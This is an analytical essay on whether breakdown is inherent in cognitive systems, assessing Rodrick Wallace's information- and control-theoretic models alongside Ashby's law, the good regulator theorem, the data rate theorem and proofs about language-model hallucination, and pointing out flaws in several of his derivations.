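# Whether dysfunction in cognitive systems is inherent: arguments from control theory and limited resources

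## What does it mean to say that failure is inherent in a cognitive system?

A cognitive system, in the broad sense that some theoretical biologists use, is anything that selects one action from several in response to signals. Animals, immune systems, firms, trading programs and language models all do this, and all of them sometimes go wrong. Some theorists hold that a certain amount of failure is inherent in the activity itself, because these systems must perceive, choose and act with incomplete information and limited resources, often against opponents. Engineers and physicians, by contrast, usually look for the cause of a breakdown and try to remove it, on the assumption that a better design or treatment would have prevented it.

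Rodrick Wallace, a psychiatric epidemiologist at the New York State Psychiatric Institute, puts this position most directly. In *Still No Free Lunch* (2025), he writes that the failure of regulation is "not a bug but an inherent feature" of embodied cognition, meaning cognition that must act on a real environment in real time. He applies the claim to mental illness in people and to "hallucinations" in language models, which are fluent false statements.

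This work often uses the example of a driver on a twisting, potholed road, which *On the Inherent Instability of Biocognition* (Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait, 2022) sets at night. The driver has to see each bend and turn the wheel before the car gets there. This is easy at 30 kilometres an hour. At 120, the driver has a quarter of the time for each bend, and at some speed no driver can respond quickly enough, so the car leaves the road. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the car or the driver. But the driver could have slowed down, which matters for what "inherent" can mean.

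### Choice, regulation and stability

Wallace defines cognition as the ability to choose one or a few of the available actions in response to internal or external signals. The definition comes from Henri Atlan and Irun Cohen's work on the immune system. A choice reduces uncertainty, and information theory measures that reduction in bits. For example, a driver who picks one of eight equally likely manoeuvres resolves three bits, because 2³ = 8. Wallace can therefore apply the theorems of information theory to anything that chooses. The definition is broad enough to include a thermostat that switches the heating on or off, so a result about "cognition" in this sense is a result about controllers in general and need not reveal anything special about minds.

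A regulator observes a system's behaviour and corrects it to keep it within tolerable limits. It can be part of that system or a second system alongside it. Blood pressure has to rise and fall with the body's needs without going too high or too low. The immune system has to destroy pathogens and leave healthy tissue alone. Institutions regulate themselves with laws and doctrine. In each case the regulator works by feedback, using information about the result of one action to help determine the next. Noise, meaning random disturbance in the signals or surroundings, makes that information less reliable.

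The regulator matters more when a system is unstable. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, but a stick balanced on a finger keeps tipping until the hand moves to correct it. Control engineers call the stick unstable, and the data rate theorem gives the minimum rate at which feedback must carry information to keep such a system stable. Wallace and colleagues hold that most cognitive processes are unstable in the same way. On their account, when the regulator falls short, blood pressure soars, the immune system attacks its host, conscious animals hallucinate and the car goes off the road.

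### Two accounts of dysfunction

A breakdown counts as a dysfunction only relative to a standard that the system has failed to meet. Jerome Wakefield, a theorist of psychiatry, takes this standard from evolution. In his "harmful dysfunction" analysis, a feature of an organism is dysfunctional when it fails to perform the function for which natural selection favoured it. A dysfunction is a disorder only if it also harms the individual, as judged by the surrounding society. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, so a heart that pumps badly is dysfunctional, and a person disabled by it has a disorder.

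Engineers define failure relative to a system's function. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A written specification usually settles what counts as correct, but they also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that describes its function badly. For example, if a braking system's specification covers pedestrians but omits cyclists, the system has failed when it hits a cyclist. They also distinguish a failure from its causes. A fault, such as a mistaken line of code, produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. The error becomes a failure only if it affects the service the system delivers, and many errors never do.

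An event can count as a failure under either account without counting as one under the other. Suppose oncoming headlights dazzle the driver for two seconds and the car drifts over the centre line. Human eyes have always recovered slowly from sudden glare, so no selected function has failed and Wakefield would find no dysfunction. An engineer who requires the car and driver to keep to their lane would record a failure. Now suppose the driver has lost the sense of smell after an infection. A selected function has failed, and most people would regard the loss as a harm, so the case meets Wakefield's conditions for a disorder. The engineer would record no failure, because the car stays in its lane.

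Wakefield's critics doubt that evolution provides such a clear standard. *Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis* argues that the same trait can be both advantageous and disadvantageous under selection, so more than one description of what has failed fits the facts, and choosing between them involves values. Fagerberg (2023), reviewing a volume of essays on Wakefield's work, reports a related objection from Andreas De Block and Jonathan Sholl, who argue that harm and dysfunction are harder to separate than Wakefield thinks. The engineer's standard is easier to apply, but only where someone has decided what the system is for.

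A definition of dysfunction that covers immune systems as well as software has to be broad. Dysfunction here means a system's failure to do what its designers intended, what natural selection favoured or what its users require. This definition doesn't require harm, so an error that hurts nobody counts as dysfunction. That makes it easier to prove that dysfunction is inherent, but it also makes the conclusion much less alarming.

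### Four readings of "unavoidable"

Theorists who call failure unavoidable can mean at least four things, and a proof of one is seldom a proof of the others.

1. Eventual failure: if the system runs for ever, it fails at some time with probability one.
2. An error floor: no design can bring the rate of error below some fixed level above zero.
3. No all-round design: every design does badly on some kind of demand.
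4. A defeating case: for any given design there is some situation, however rare, in which it fails.

Eventual failure can be the weakest sense in which failure is inherent, though it sounds the most ominous, because it can be certain even when failure is very unlikely during a system's working life. If a machine has one chance in a million of failing in any year, regardless of its age, the probability that it survives $n$ years is $(1 - 10^{-6})^n$. This shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the machine will certainly fail at some time. But the average wait is a million years, and the chance of a failure over a working life of fifty years is about one in 20,000. An operator with a million such machines should still expect about one failure a year. Eventual failure is also certain only if the risk doesn't fall too fast. If engineers learned enough to halve the risk every year, the yearly risks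 would add up to two in a million, and the machine would almost certainly never fail.

The claim that a system will eventually fail is also hard to test. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems where separate faults interact in unexpected ways and where trouble in one part quickly affects the rest. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a record free of such accidents never rules out a future one. Even a century of safe operation is therefore compatible with Perrow's claim.

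An error floor is a stronger claim, since a fixed chance of failure on every independent trial makes eventual failure certain. Whether anyone would notice the floor depends on its height. Wallace and colleagues use a standard formula for the information needed to keep the average size of an error within a given limit. Turned round, it gives the smallest mean squared error, $D$, that $R$ bits allow when the quantity to be tracked varies in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$:

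$$D = \sigma^2 \, 2^{-2R}$$

Suppose the right position for the car varies from bend to bend with a standard deviation of one metre. With three bits of information per bend, the driver's typical error is at least 12.5 centimetres; with four bits, it is at least 6.25. No finite number of bits brings it to zero. Now suppose the car has half a metre to spare on each side, the driver achieves the minimum error, and that error also follows a bell curve. With three bits, the car crosses the line about once in 16,000 bends; with four, about once in 800 trillion. One extra bit therefore reduces the minimum failure rate from a level that would worry a road authority to one so low that no driver will ever cross the line.

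The claim that no design is good all round is about trade-offs, in which handling one kind of demand better means handling another worse. Its best-known source is the "no free lunch" theorems by David Wolpert and William Macready, from which Wallace takes a title. They show that a search method that does especially well on one class of problems does worse on others. Similarly, an immune system that attacks more readily may clear infections faster but damage the body's own tissue more often. How much such a weakness matters depends on which demands arise, so tyres that are useless on ice are no drawback for someone who drives only in the desert.

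Language models are an example of how a failure can be inevitable but rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof by Xu and colleagues. It shows that acceptable answers can be assigned to questions in such a way that every possible language model errs on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture or training data. It also proves that, in the same setting, the probability of an error can be made as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. The two results are compatible because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, suppose a model answers wrongly whenever a prompt exceeds a million characters. There are infinitely many such prompts, but if only one prompt in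 a billion is that long, users will see this error once in a billion prompts.

### Frequency, severity and repair

All four readings concern whether failures exist or must eventually happen, not how often they happen, how much damage they do or how long they last. Each of those questions needs its own evidence. Ohio University's *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow's "normal" accidents may be common or rare, and quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Summaries easily lose this distinction. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), an entry on a US government site about patient safety, describes the theory as holding that a major accident becomes almost inevitable in some settings, but gives no timescale. The physician Richard Cook is more careful in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), which calls transport, health care and power generation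 irreducibly hazardous but adds that people can sometimes change how often they are exposed to the hazard.

Severity varies just as widely. Avižienis and colleagues describe systems that lose some functions but continue in a degraded mode, with slow or limited service that still meets the most urgent needs. They call the return from incorrect to correct service "service restoration", and its speed can matter more than the number of failures. A server that fails once a day and recovers within a second is available more than 99.99 per cent of the time, while one that runs for ten years and then takes a year to repair is available about 91 per cent of the time. Under one of their definitions, therefore, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. A system that provably must fail at some point can still meet this standard. If a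 single failure could kill thousands of people, however, even rare failures may be unacceptable.

### The premises, and what a bug would be

The case for expecting a cognitive system to fail, rather than just allowing that it might, rests on the conditions it operates in. Wallace describes these conditions as fog, friction and adversarial intent, borrowing the vocabulary of the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. Wallace (2025), in *Hallucination, panic, and exhaustion in embodied cognition*, concludes that all embodied cognition, whether in individuals, machines or institutions, is inherently unstable under these conditions.

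The first premise is uncertainty, since signals are noisy and incomplete and conditions change. The second is limited resources. *Still No Free Lunch* lists at least three that every such system needs: the rate at which its parts can communicate, the rate at which information comes in from outside, and the rate at which energy or materials arrive. Time is another, since Wallace models friction as delay in responding. The third premise is adversarial pressure, from a pathogen, a predator, a rival firm or a hacker. An adversary makes rare failures matter much more because it can trigger them deliberately. A prompt that turns up by chance once in a billion times hardly matters until somebody finds it and types it in on purpose. Wallace concedes, however, that the results in *Still No Free Lunch* may not hold in adversarial settings without further assumptions or new proofs, so the formal argument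 supports this premise less firmly than the military language suggests.

The mathematics does not predict breakdown without further premises. *Beyond Index Hacking* (2026), the latest statement of Wallace's position, presents the limit theorems of information and control theory as necessary conditions, and compares models that ignore them to perpetual motion machines. But a driver who takes in information faster than the road requires has met the necessary condition. To predict a crash, one has to add that the road will sooner or later require more than the driver can take in, because the fog thickens, the driver tires or a pursuer forces the pace.

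A bug, unlike an inherent failure, is a defect that someone can remove without giving up anything else of value. A driver with a misted windscreen can wipe it and see better without slowing down. A driver who is going too fast for the bends can also become safer, but only by slowing down and arriving later. Of the two risks, only the one from speed is inherent, and only for this driver, on this road, with this need to arrive on time. Anyone who calls a failure inherent therefore has to say which requirements and resources they are holding fixed.

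Wallace offers hallucination as a model case of an inherent feature. Suzuki and colleagues reply to the computability proofs that where hallucination causes trouble in practice, the fault lies in the training data or the algorithm. If a better algorithm removes the errors with no drawback, they were a bug. But better data usually costs money, and a model that declines to answer whenever it is unsure will withhold some true answers along with the false ones. Errors that developers can remove only by accepting such drawbacks are closer to an inherent feature than to a bug.

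## How does Rodrick Wallace derive failure from information and control theory?

Wallace has argued for more than twenty years that no repair will stop complex cognitive systems from breaking down, but his explanation has changed. In 2005 he blamed a mind or machine's prolonged exposure to harmful surroundings. In his recent papers he blames a shortage of control, which occurs when noise, delay or scarce resources leave the regulator unable to keep up.

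### From machine psychiatry to a general theory

Wallace (2005), in *Entering the blackboard jungle*, asked how conscious machines would go wrong. He started from global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's account of consciousness as a shared blackboard where many specialised, unconscious processes post information for one another. He then applied the rate distortion theorem, which gives the lowest channel capacity that can carry a message while keeping average error within a chosen limit. From this he argued that an outside source can, given enough time, write a distorted image of itself on the workspace, and that the result is a disorder if the source is harmful. Engineers would find no "bug in the program" to fix and would need a new discipline of "machine psychiatry". They could retrain the machine, but this might also erase the skills that made it worth building.

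*A Global Workspace perspective on mental disorders* (Wallace, 2005), a companion paper, applies the same argument to people. Wallace claims there that some dysfunction becomes inevitable, provided that the source is harmful and the exposure is sufficient. He therefore mainly recommends limiting people's exposure, which he treats as a matter of social justice and public policy. If a government can prevent a disorder by changing the environment, the disorder isn't inherent in cognition.

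Control theory became more prominent in Wallace's later work. In *How AI founders on adversarial landscapes of fog and friction* (2022), he claimed to have found sufficient conditions for sudden failure in every kind of real-time cognition. He later wrote about necessary conditions for stability, which is compatible with this because violating such a condition is sufficient for failure. Also in 2022, Wallace and colleagues derived a version of the data rate theorem from rate distortion theory. *Innate and Adaptive Regulation of Cognition* (2024) added learned regulation to the built-in kind. *Still No Free Lunch* (December 2025) extends the mathematics to many cooperating modules, and *Beyond Index Hacking* (preprint, August 2026) extends it to agents with different aims and cultures. The December 2025 paper contains the derivation behind the claim that failure is inherent.

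### From choices to a single measure of resources

Wallace begins by treating the choices a cognitive process makes as the output of an information source, which in mathematics is anything that emits symbols with definite probabilities. A record of a driver's choices (brake, left, left, accelerate) has this form, since some sequences are common and most never occur. Wallace calls this source "dual" to the cognitive process.

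The theorems of information theory describe very long messages from sources whose statistics stay the same. Wallace assumes that a real system stays close to this ideal for long enough for the theorems to apply. That is plausible for an hour of ordinary driving but much less so for a skid, which is the kind of failure the theory is supposed to explain.

Each part of the system needs some channel capacity, $R$, to keep the average gap between what it intends and what it observes within a set limit. It also needs the three resources listed earlier, whose rates Wallace labels $C$ (communication), $H$ (sensing) and $M$ (materials). Because these affect one another, he arranges them in a three-by-three matrix and compresses the matrix into a single number, $Z$. The simplest candidate for $Z$ is $C \times H \times M$, though he doubts the real relationship is so simple.

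Compressing the resources into a single index $Z$ ignores the fact that real drivers need a minimum of each resource and can't replace one with another. If $Z$ is a product, for example, a driver who sees half as well could make up for it with twice the fuel. Wallace presents the single index as a first approximation and refers to earlier work on the difficulties of using more than one. The components of $Z$ are also hard to measure. Sayood (2018), in *Information Theory and Cognition*, reports estimates of the capacity of a single nerve cell or fibre that range from 3 bits per second to an upper bound of about 4,000, depending on the cell and on how researchers assume it encodes signals. Nobody has a comparable figure for a whole immune system or a firm.

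### Treating cognition and its regulator as a physical system

Next, *Still No Free Lunch* pairs a cognitive system with a regulator and treats the two like a physical system at some temperature. In physics, the Boltzmann distribution says that the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy divided by the temperature. Wallace replaces energy with $R$ and temperature with $gZ$, where $g$ measures how well the system can use its resources. He justifies the first substitution with an argument by the physicists Charles Bennett and Richard Feynman that a machine could in principle convert information into work.

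With subscript 1 for the cognitive part and 2 for the regulator, the pair shares a quantity $F$, modelled on free energy, which in physics is the energy available to do work:

$$e^{-F/\langle g \rangle} = e^{-R_1/(g_1 Z_1)} + e^{-R_2/(g_2 Z_2)}$$

Here $\langle g \rangle$ is an average temperature, the geometric mean of $g_1Z_1$ and $g_2Z_2$. From $F$ Wallace constructs an analogue of entropy:

$$S = -F + Z_1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial Z_1} + Z_2 \frac{\partial F}{\partial Z_2}$$

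He then borrows a rule from Lars Onsager's work on thermodynamics, by which each resource rate changes in proportion to the slope of $S$. The system reaches a steady state when both slopes are zero. Three sets of solutions satisfy this, and Wallace keeps the one he considers physically meaningful:

$$\frac{R_1}{g_1 Z_1} = \frac{R_2}{g_2 Z_2} = X$$

The ratio $X$ is the capacity that each part needs per unit of usable resource, and in the steady state it is the same for both parts. If a driver relies on a lane-keeping system that needs twice as much channel capacity as the driver and uses resources equally well, the system takes twice as many resources as the driver in the steady state.

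Wallace sees a route to failure here, because extreme values of $R_1$, $g_1$ or $Z_1$ can push the regulator's demand for resources, $Z_2$, beyond what anyone can supply. He concludes that enough environmental stress can break the pair. Rearranging the equation shows when that would happen:

$$Z_2 = \frac{g_1 R_2}{g_2 R_1} Z_1$$

The regulator's demand, $Z_2$, rises if its own task gets harder (higher $R_2$) or if the cognitive part draws more resources (higher $Z_1$). But if the road gets harder for the driver alone, $R_1$ rises and the regulator's demand falls. Doubling $R_1$ halves $Z_2$ if everything else stays fixed. Stress on the cognitive part therefore overloads the regulator only if it also raises $R_2$ or $Z_1$, and the equation does not imply that it does.

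### How the demand grows with the number of modules

Wallace then moves from a pair to $n$ identical modules that all have the same $X$. The sum now has $n$ equal terms, so under the Boltzmann distribution

$$e^{-F/\langle g \rangle} = n e^{-X}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{F}{\langle g \rangle} = X - \ln n.$$

He requires this quantity to be real and not negative. That gives a threshold, $X_C = \ln n$, below which he regards the system as unstable. At the threshold, the resource rates of all the modules add up to

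$$Z_C = \frac{nR}{g \ln n}.$$

If $R/g = 1$, the total is 4.34 for ten modules and 6.68 for twenty. Giving each of ten modules its own regulator therefore doubles the number of modules but raises the total by only 54 per cent. Wallace describes this type of increase as small compared with the large gain in stability. But the gain in stability doesn't appear in the equation, which counts the ten regulators as ten more modules of the same kind.

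The saving also depends on the choice of distribution. Extreme values are very rare under a Boltzmann distribution but fairly common under a Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails and a threshold of $\sqrt{n-1}$.

| Modules | Threshold $X$, Boltzmann | Total $Z$, Boltzmann | Threshold $X$, Cauchy | Total $Z$, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.34 | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 6.68 | 4.36 | 4.59 |
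| 1,000 | 6.91 | 144.8 | 31.6 | 31.6 |

The two totals differ by less than a third for ten modules, but for a thousand, one is more than four times the other. Wallace expects different kinds of system to follow different distributions, so anyone using the formula has to find out which distribution applies.

### Friction, fog and levels of command

To represent friction, Wallace lets $X$ approach its highest value gradually:

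$$X(t) = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(1 - e^{-\alpha t}\right)$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means a slower response. In Wallace's worked examples $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, so $X$ never exceeds 3. If $X$ starts at zero, a system of ten modules would pass the earlier threshold, $\ln 10$ or 2.30, after about 1.5 units of time, and a system of twenty would pass its own after about 6.6. A system of twenty-one would never reach its threshold, because $\ln 21$ is 3.04. In the full version of the model, the average channel capacity that the system needs has $X - \ln n$ in the denominator and can grow without limit near the threshold. Wallace finds narrow ranges in which the system could work, with unattainable demands for capacity on either side.

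Fog enters as random noise of strength $\sigma$, whose effect grows with $X$. As the noise and the number of modules increase, the steady states break up. Wallace also finds that two slightly different forms of delay respond very differently to the same noise. The effect of noise also depends on the distribution. In *Innate and Adaptive Regulation of Cognition*, a Boltzmann system needs a faster rate of cognition as noise rises, whatever its resources, so one that cannot exceed a rate of 0.6 fails when the noise goes much above 1. Under a Cauchy distribution, noise narrows the range of resource rates in which the system can operate, and extra learned regulation widens this range considerably when noise is low.

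In *Detailed Command vs. Mission Command*, Wallace (2025) uses the same tools to compare two ways of running an organisation. Under "mission command", superiors set the goal and leave subordinates to decide how to reach it. Under "detailed command", decisions pass through a further level. Wallace models mission command with a single exponential distribution and detailed command with an Erlang distribution, which describes the sum of two exponential steps. He then plots the rate of cognition against arousal, meaning how strongly circumstances press the system to act. Mission command performs well over a broad middle range of arousal. He labels the breakdown below that range "hallucination" and the one above it "panic". Detailed command works only in two narrow bands. With a more favourable choice of constant, the bands merge, but performance remains poor.

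*Still No Free Lunch* repeats the comparison with noise added. Enough noise destabilises both systems, and the two-stage one is at best slightly stable. Wallace then considers a four-stage system, which fails with any noise under the original constants. But when he changes the constants, the system needs a minimum amount of noise to detect signals. The mathematics doesn't fix these constants, so the model can predict either result until someone measures them.

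The comparison also leaves out the usual reason for a second stage, which is to catch mistakes made at the first. Wallace took the multi-stage idea from models of cancer, where more stages protect the body because, as he notes in his 2005 papers, several safeguards must fail before a tumour can develop. The extra stage in the command models can only do harm because it has no errors to catch.

### Does the threshold mark a failure?

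Wallace treats a system as stable when his equations have a real-valued solution, which for the threshold must also be non-negative. When they don't, he infers a breakdown by analogy with physics, where complex-valued solutions can signal a sudden change such as boiling. The threshold $\ln n$ is where $F$ changes sign, and it involves no complex numbers, since $X - \ln n$ is real for every positive $X$. A physical system with $n$ states of equal energy has a free energy of the same form, which turns negative at high temperatures without the system becoming unstable. The capacity demands in the friction model are a better reason to worry about the threshold, though they depend on the same free energy borrowed from physics.

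With other distributions, the equation may have no solution below the threshold. In that case, the model doesn't have the steady state Wallace assumed. To conclude that a real system would fail, he would also need to describe what it does instead, since it might settle into a different state or work more slowly.

The test is clearly too strict in the case of delay. Wallace considers a system that corrects its errors at a rate $\alpha$ but reacts to information that is $\tau$ seconds old, like someone adjusting a shower whose water takes time to arrive. He puts the start of "thrashing instability" at $\alpha\tau = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where the solution becomes complex. A complex solution here means that the system oscillates, but the oscillations die away as long as $\alpha\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, about 1.57. If $\alpha$ is 1 per second, a delay of half a second makes the water run slightly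 too hot or too cold before it settles, while a delay of two seconds makes the swings grow. Both showers fail Wallace's test, although the delay can be more than four times his limit before the system becomes unstable.

There is a further problem with the direction of the threshold. Since $X = R/(gZ)$, a larger supply of resources makes $X$ smaller, and the condition $X \geq \ln n$ becomes

$$Z \leq \frac{nR}{g \ln n}.$$

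According to the formula, ten modules can therefore receive at most 4.34 and remain stable, so a supply of 2 would be safe but 6 would not. *Still No Free Lunch* treats this threshold as a minimum that the system has to meet. By the paper's own definitions it is a maximum, so the "saving" from pairing modules with regulators disappears. Pairing less than doubles the total because each module's maximum share falls from 0.43 to 0.33.

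Wallace also derives a minimum for the total at the threshold, $Z_C \geq eR/g$, where $e$ is about 2.72. But $n/\ln n$ is at least $e$ for any number of modules $n$ above one, so every system at the threshold satisfies this condition. It therefore can't be used to infer how many resources a system needs to survive.

If $R$ is the capacity that a module has, rather than the capacity it needs, the threshold $R \geq gZ \ln n$ can be read as a minimum for control. A system with more resources then needs more control, much as a faster car needs a quicker driver. This reading fits the comparison of $gZ$ with temperature. But $Z$ would no longer be the resources needed for stability, and using resources better (a higher $g$) would raise the minimum, whereas Wallace says that raising $g$ lowers the total resources required.

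### From "fails under stress" to "inevitable"

Even if these problems were solved, the models would show at most that every design fails when stress exceeds some level. Wallace concludes in *Still No Free Lunch* that failure is an inevitable feature of cognition in "any and all configurations", and uses this to argue against relying on AI in nuclear command. Inevitable failure is a different claim, because a system may never face that much stress, just as most bridges never carry a load that would break them.

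Wallace gets from there to eventual failure by adding that embodied systems will always meet rising noise in chaotic or hostile surroundings. If noise does rise without limit, any system with a finite tolerance will fail. But whether it does is an empirical question about particular environments, and systems can often leave a harsh one.

The phrase "any and all" is also broader than the calculations, which cover a few distributions and two forms of delay. Wallace concedes, in a list of limitations he credits to a reviewer, that his functions are simplifications, that real systems may deviate from them and that his sensitivity analysis doesn't establish universality. He describes validation as "minimal by design" and says readers should treat the thresholds as testable predictions rather than established facts. He has doubts about adversarial settings, and also about those where conditions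 change quickly or a system's history strongly affects its behaviour.

### Reviewers, consensus and Shannon's warning

The journal *Entropy* published the reports of both referees on the 2022 paper by Wallace, Leonova and Gochhait. Neither referee asked for data. Chih-yuan Tseng found only "mild issues" but asked what "entropy" meant in this framework and why the authors assumed that one of their functions had an inverse. They replied that they had strengthened the argument about entropy. To defend the inverse, they compared the function to the force a driver uses to steer round a pothole, and said an observer could work back from that force to the signal that prompted it. The second, anonymous referee praised the paper for making a simple and often neglected point, and noted that one can always remove noise from the channel by counting more of the environment as part of the controller. The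 authors added this to the paper and replied that it is seldom possible in real time.

Tseng's question about entropy concerned a step that the later work depends on. When Wallace and colleagues first used it, they found that without control the average squared error grows with the square root of time. They took this for Brownian motion, the random drift of a particle in a fluid, and the apparent match encouraged them to extend the method to other systems. But in Brownian motion the typical distance grows with the square root of time, so the squared distance grows in proportion to time. Between one second and a hundred, the squared error in their model increases tenfold, while a drifting particle's squared distance increases a hundredfold. They did call their later use of the same step "a very crude model" that nobody should expect to apply universally.

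*Still No Free Lunch* also has an appendix, presented as a consensus on psychopathology and regulation, which reports that researchers in several fields have independently reached similar conclusions. Wallace states that Perplexity AI, a chatbot that searches the web, wrote it. Its references include a Wikipedia article on the modularity of mind and Sayood's review, which covers where information theory helps to explain experiments on cognition, not whether cognition must fail. Sayood also warns against applying the theory indiscriminately. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence of a consensus, particularly when the prompt may have described the conclusion that the summary was meant to support.

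Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave the same warning much earlier, in *The Bandwagon* (Shannon, 1956). He complained that researchers in psychology, economics and other fields were adopting his terms too readily. He expected many of the ideas to prove useful there, but only through "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification". If people sometimes behave like ideal decoders, he wrote, that is an experimental fact and not a mathematical one. By the same standard, Wallace's theorems may be sound, but his claim that they govern panic or psychosis remains a hypothesis. *Beyond Index Hacking* argues that research on AI safety has plenty of theory and measurement but almost nothing to connect them. Wallace's own work has the same gap. He has promised new statistical tools in his papers since 2022, and the 2026 preprint still describes them as tools others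 could build from the models.

### What the models could predict

The strongest argument for the models is that they could be tested. Wallace compares them to regression, which researchers use to analyse data without assuming that it explains the world by itself. On this view, distributions such as the Boltzmann and the Erlang are benchmarks, and researchers could examine which one a real organisation or organism resembles.

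The comparison of command structures comes closest to a usable prediction. Wallace suggests that an organisation is in trouble if its decision times follow an Erlang distribution with more than one stage. Researchers could check for this distribution in ordinary records. If a one-stage office takes ten days on average to reach a decision, the standard deviation should also be about ten days, and a request that has waited a week should be no more likely to get an answer tomorrow than a new one. In a two-stage office with the same average, the standard deviation should be about seven days, very quick answers should be rare, and the chance of an answer on any given day should rise as the wait goes on. Researchers could then see whether offices with the two-stage pattern cope worse when conditions change suddenly.

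Such a test would have to fix its assumptions in advance. Under Wallace's models, a researcher can choose among at least eight distributions and two forms of delay, set two free constants, and use any increasing function for the effect of the number of modules. With that much freedom, the researcher could fit almost any pattern after seeing the data. Wallace himself made this objection to neural network models of mental disorder in 2005. Citing a critic named Krebs, he compared them to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which astronomers could add until their model matched any observation.

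A reviewer of the 2025 paper on command suggested starting by estimating an organisation's delay or distortion from its records, using how long its decisions take, how many levels are involved, how often units communicate and how much the outcomes vary. Wallace printed the suggestion, said he didn't have the resources to carry it out, and invited readers to try.

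## How much information does a regulator need to keep control?

A regulator can lose control because it has too few responses, or because information about the system arrives too slowly or not at all. Control theorists have worked out exactly when this happens in simple systems. Wallace extends their central result, the data rate theorem, to cognition in general. The original theorem also gives conditions under which a regulator keeps control forever.

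### Enough responses

Suppose a gust of wind may push a car one metre left or right, or there may be no gust. The driver can steer one metre either way or hold the wheel still. The table shows the car's position afterwards.

| Gust | Steer left | Hold | Steer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes left | 2 m left | 1 m left | centre |
| None | 1 m left | centre | 1 m right |
| Pushes right | centre | 1 m right | 2 m right |

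With all three responses, the driver can return the car to the centre every time. If the steering jams and no longer turns right, the driver cannot use the other two responses to bring the car to the same place after every gust. At best, the driver can limit it to two positions, such as one metre left after a push to the left and the centre otherwise.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, generalised this as the law of requisite variety. To cancel every disturbance completely, a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances to tell apart. *The Law of Requisite Variety* puts it as an inequality:

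$$V(E) \geq V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here $V(D)$, $V(R)$ and $V(E)$ are the varieties of the disturbances, responses and outcomes, measurable in bits, and $K$ is the variety that passive buffering absorbs. Gusts move a heavier car less, so it has a larger $K$ and its driver needs fewer responses.

The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always produces two different outcomes. A regulator with too few responses therefore can't keep the outcome constant, but it fails only if the outcome varies by more than the task allows. For example, if the lane leaves more than a metre to spare on each side, a driver who just holds the wheel will stay in it after any of these gusts.

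### Does a good regulator need a model?

A regulator needs enough responses, and it also has to match them to the disturbances. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seemed to show that this matching requires a model of the system. If so, there would be a simple argument that failure is inherent, because no animal or machine can contain a full model of its surroundings.

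The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it minimizes the entropy (unpredictability) of the outcomes. They show that if a regulator sometimes responds to the same situation in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to a given situation in the same way. Conant and Ashby call it a "model" because its actions depend only on the state of the system.

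By this definition, a regulator that does the same thing in every situation is a model whenever that works best. The definition of success is just as odd, since it requires only predictable outcomes, which a driver who ends up in the same ditch every day has. Conant and Ashby also concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth suggests that their paper may have the most misleading title and summary of any mathematics paper he has seen. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani (2024) objects that the definition of a model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one.

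Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a version that does hold for every good regulator. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within acceptable states forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as signals come in. But these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. For example, the only belief might be that conditions are within the range the agent can handle. A regulator can therefore succeed without anything most people would call a model.

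Conant and Ashby also note that a regulator that responds only to errors can never remove them entirely, because an error has to occur before it can respond. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates heat only after the blood has cooled. The skin senses cold air earlier, so the cow can start to warm itself before its blood temperature falls. Regulation that responds to the cause of a disturbance in this way can in principle be perfect.

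### The data rate theorem

Ashby's law counts responses but says nothing about how quickly information must arrive. This matters most in unstable systems, where an uncorrected error grows. Consider a deviation $x$ that changes in steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + u_t + w_t$$

Here $\lambda$ is the growth factor, which is greater than 1 in an unstable system, $u_t$ is the controller's correction, and $w_t$ is a disturbance that can take any value between $-\Omega/2$ and $\Omega/2$. A sensor measures $x$ and sends the controller $R$ bits per step.

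In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter (2006) track how the controller's uncertainty changes over one step. Suppose the controller can locate $x$ only to within an interval of width $L$.

1. The sensor's message distinguishes $2^R$ cases, so it can narrow the interval to $L/2^R$.
2. The system's instability stretches the interval to $\lambda L/2^R$.
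3. The correction shifts the interval but leaves its width unchanged.
4. The new disturbance adds $\Omega$ to the width.

The width therefore changes according to

$$L_{t+1} = \frac{\lambda}{2^R} L_t + \Omega.$$

If $2^R$ is greater than $\lambda$, each message removes more uncertainty than the instability adds, and the width settles at

$$L^* = \frac{\Omega}{1 - \lambda/2^R}.$$

If $2^R$ is smaller than $\lambda$, the width grows without limit. It also does so if the two are equal, because the disturbance adds another $\Omega$ at every step. Dividing the interval into unequal pieces doesn't help, because at least one piece must be as wide as the average, and in the worst case $x$ lies in that piece every time. No single correction is right for every point in a very wide interval, so $x$ may end up very far from its target. The controller therefore needs $R > \log_2 \lambda$.

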